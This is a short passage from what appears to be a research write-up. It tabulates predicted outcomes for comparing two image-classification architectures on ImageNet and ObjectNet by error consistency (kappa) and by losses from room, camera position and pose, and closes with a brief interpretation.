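| κ on all images, with ObjectNet accuracy matched | Mixed pairs fall further below the seed baseline on ObjectNet than on ImageNet | The gap is no wider on ObjectNet | Mixed pairs stay close to the seed baseline on both sets |
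| Losses from room, camera position and pose | Different factors hurt the two architectures most | The same factors hurt both, and the weaker one loses more from each | Contrasts disappear among images that other models find equally hard |

If each architecture keeps its lead on its own list but the gap in κ is equally wide on ImageNet and ObjectNet, the architectures differ in which images they get right. But ImageNet would have shown this difference just as well as ObjectNet.
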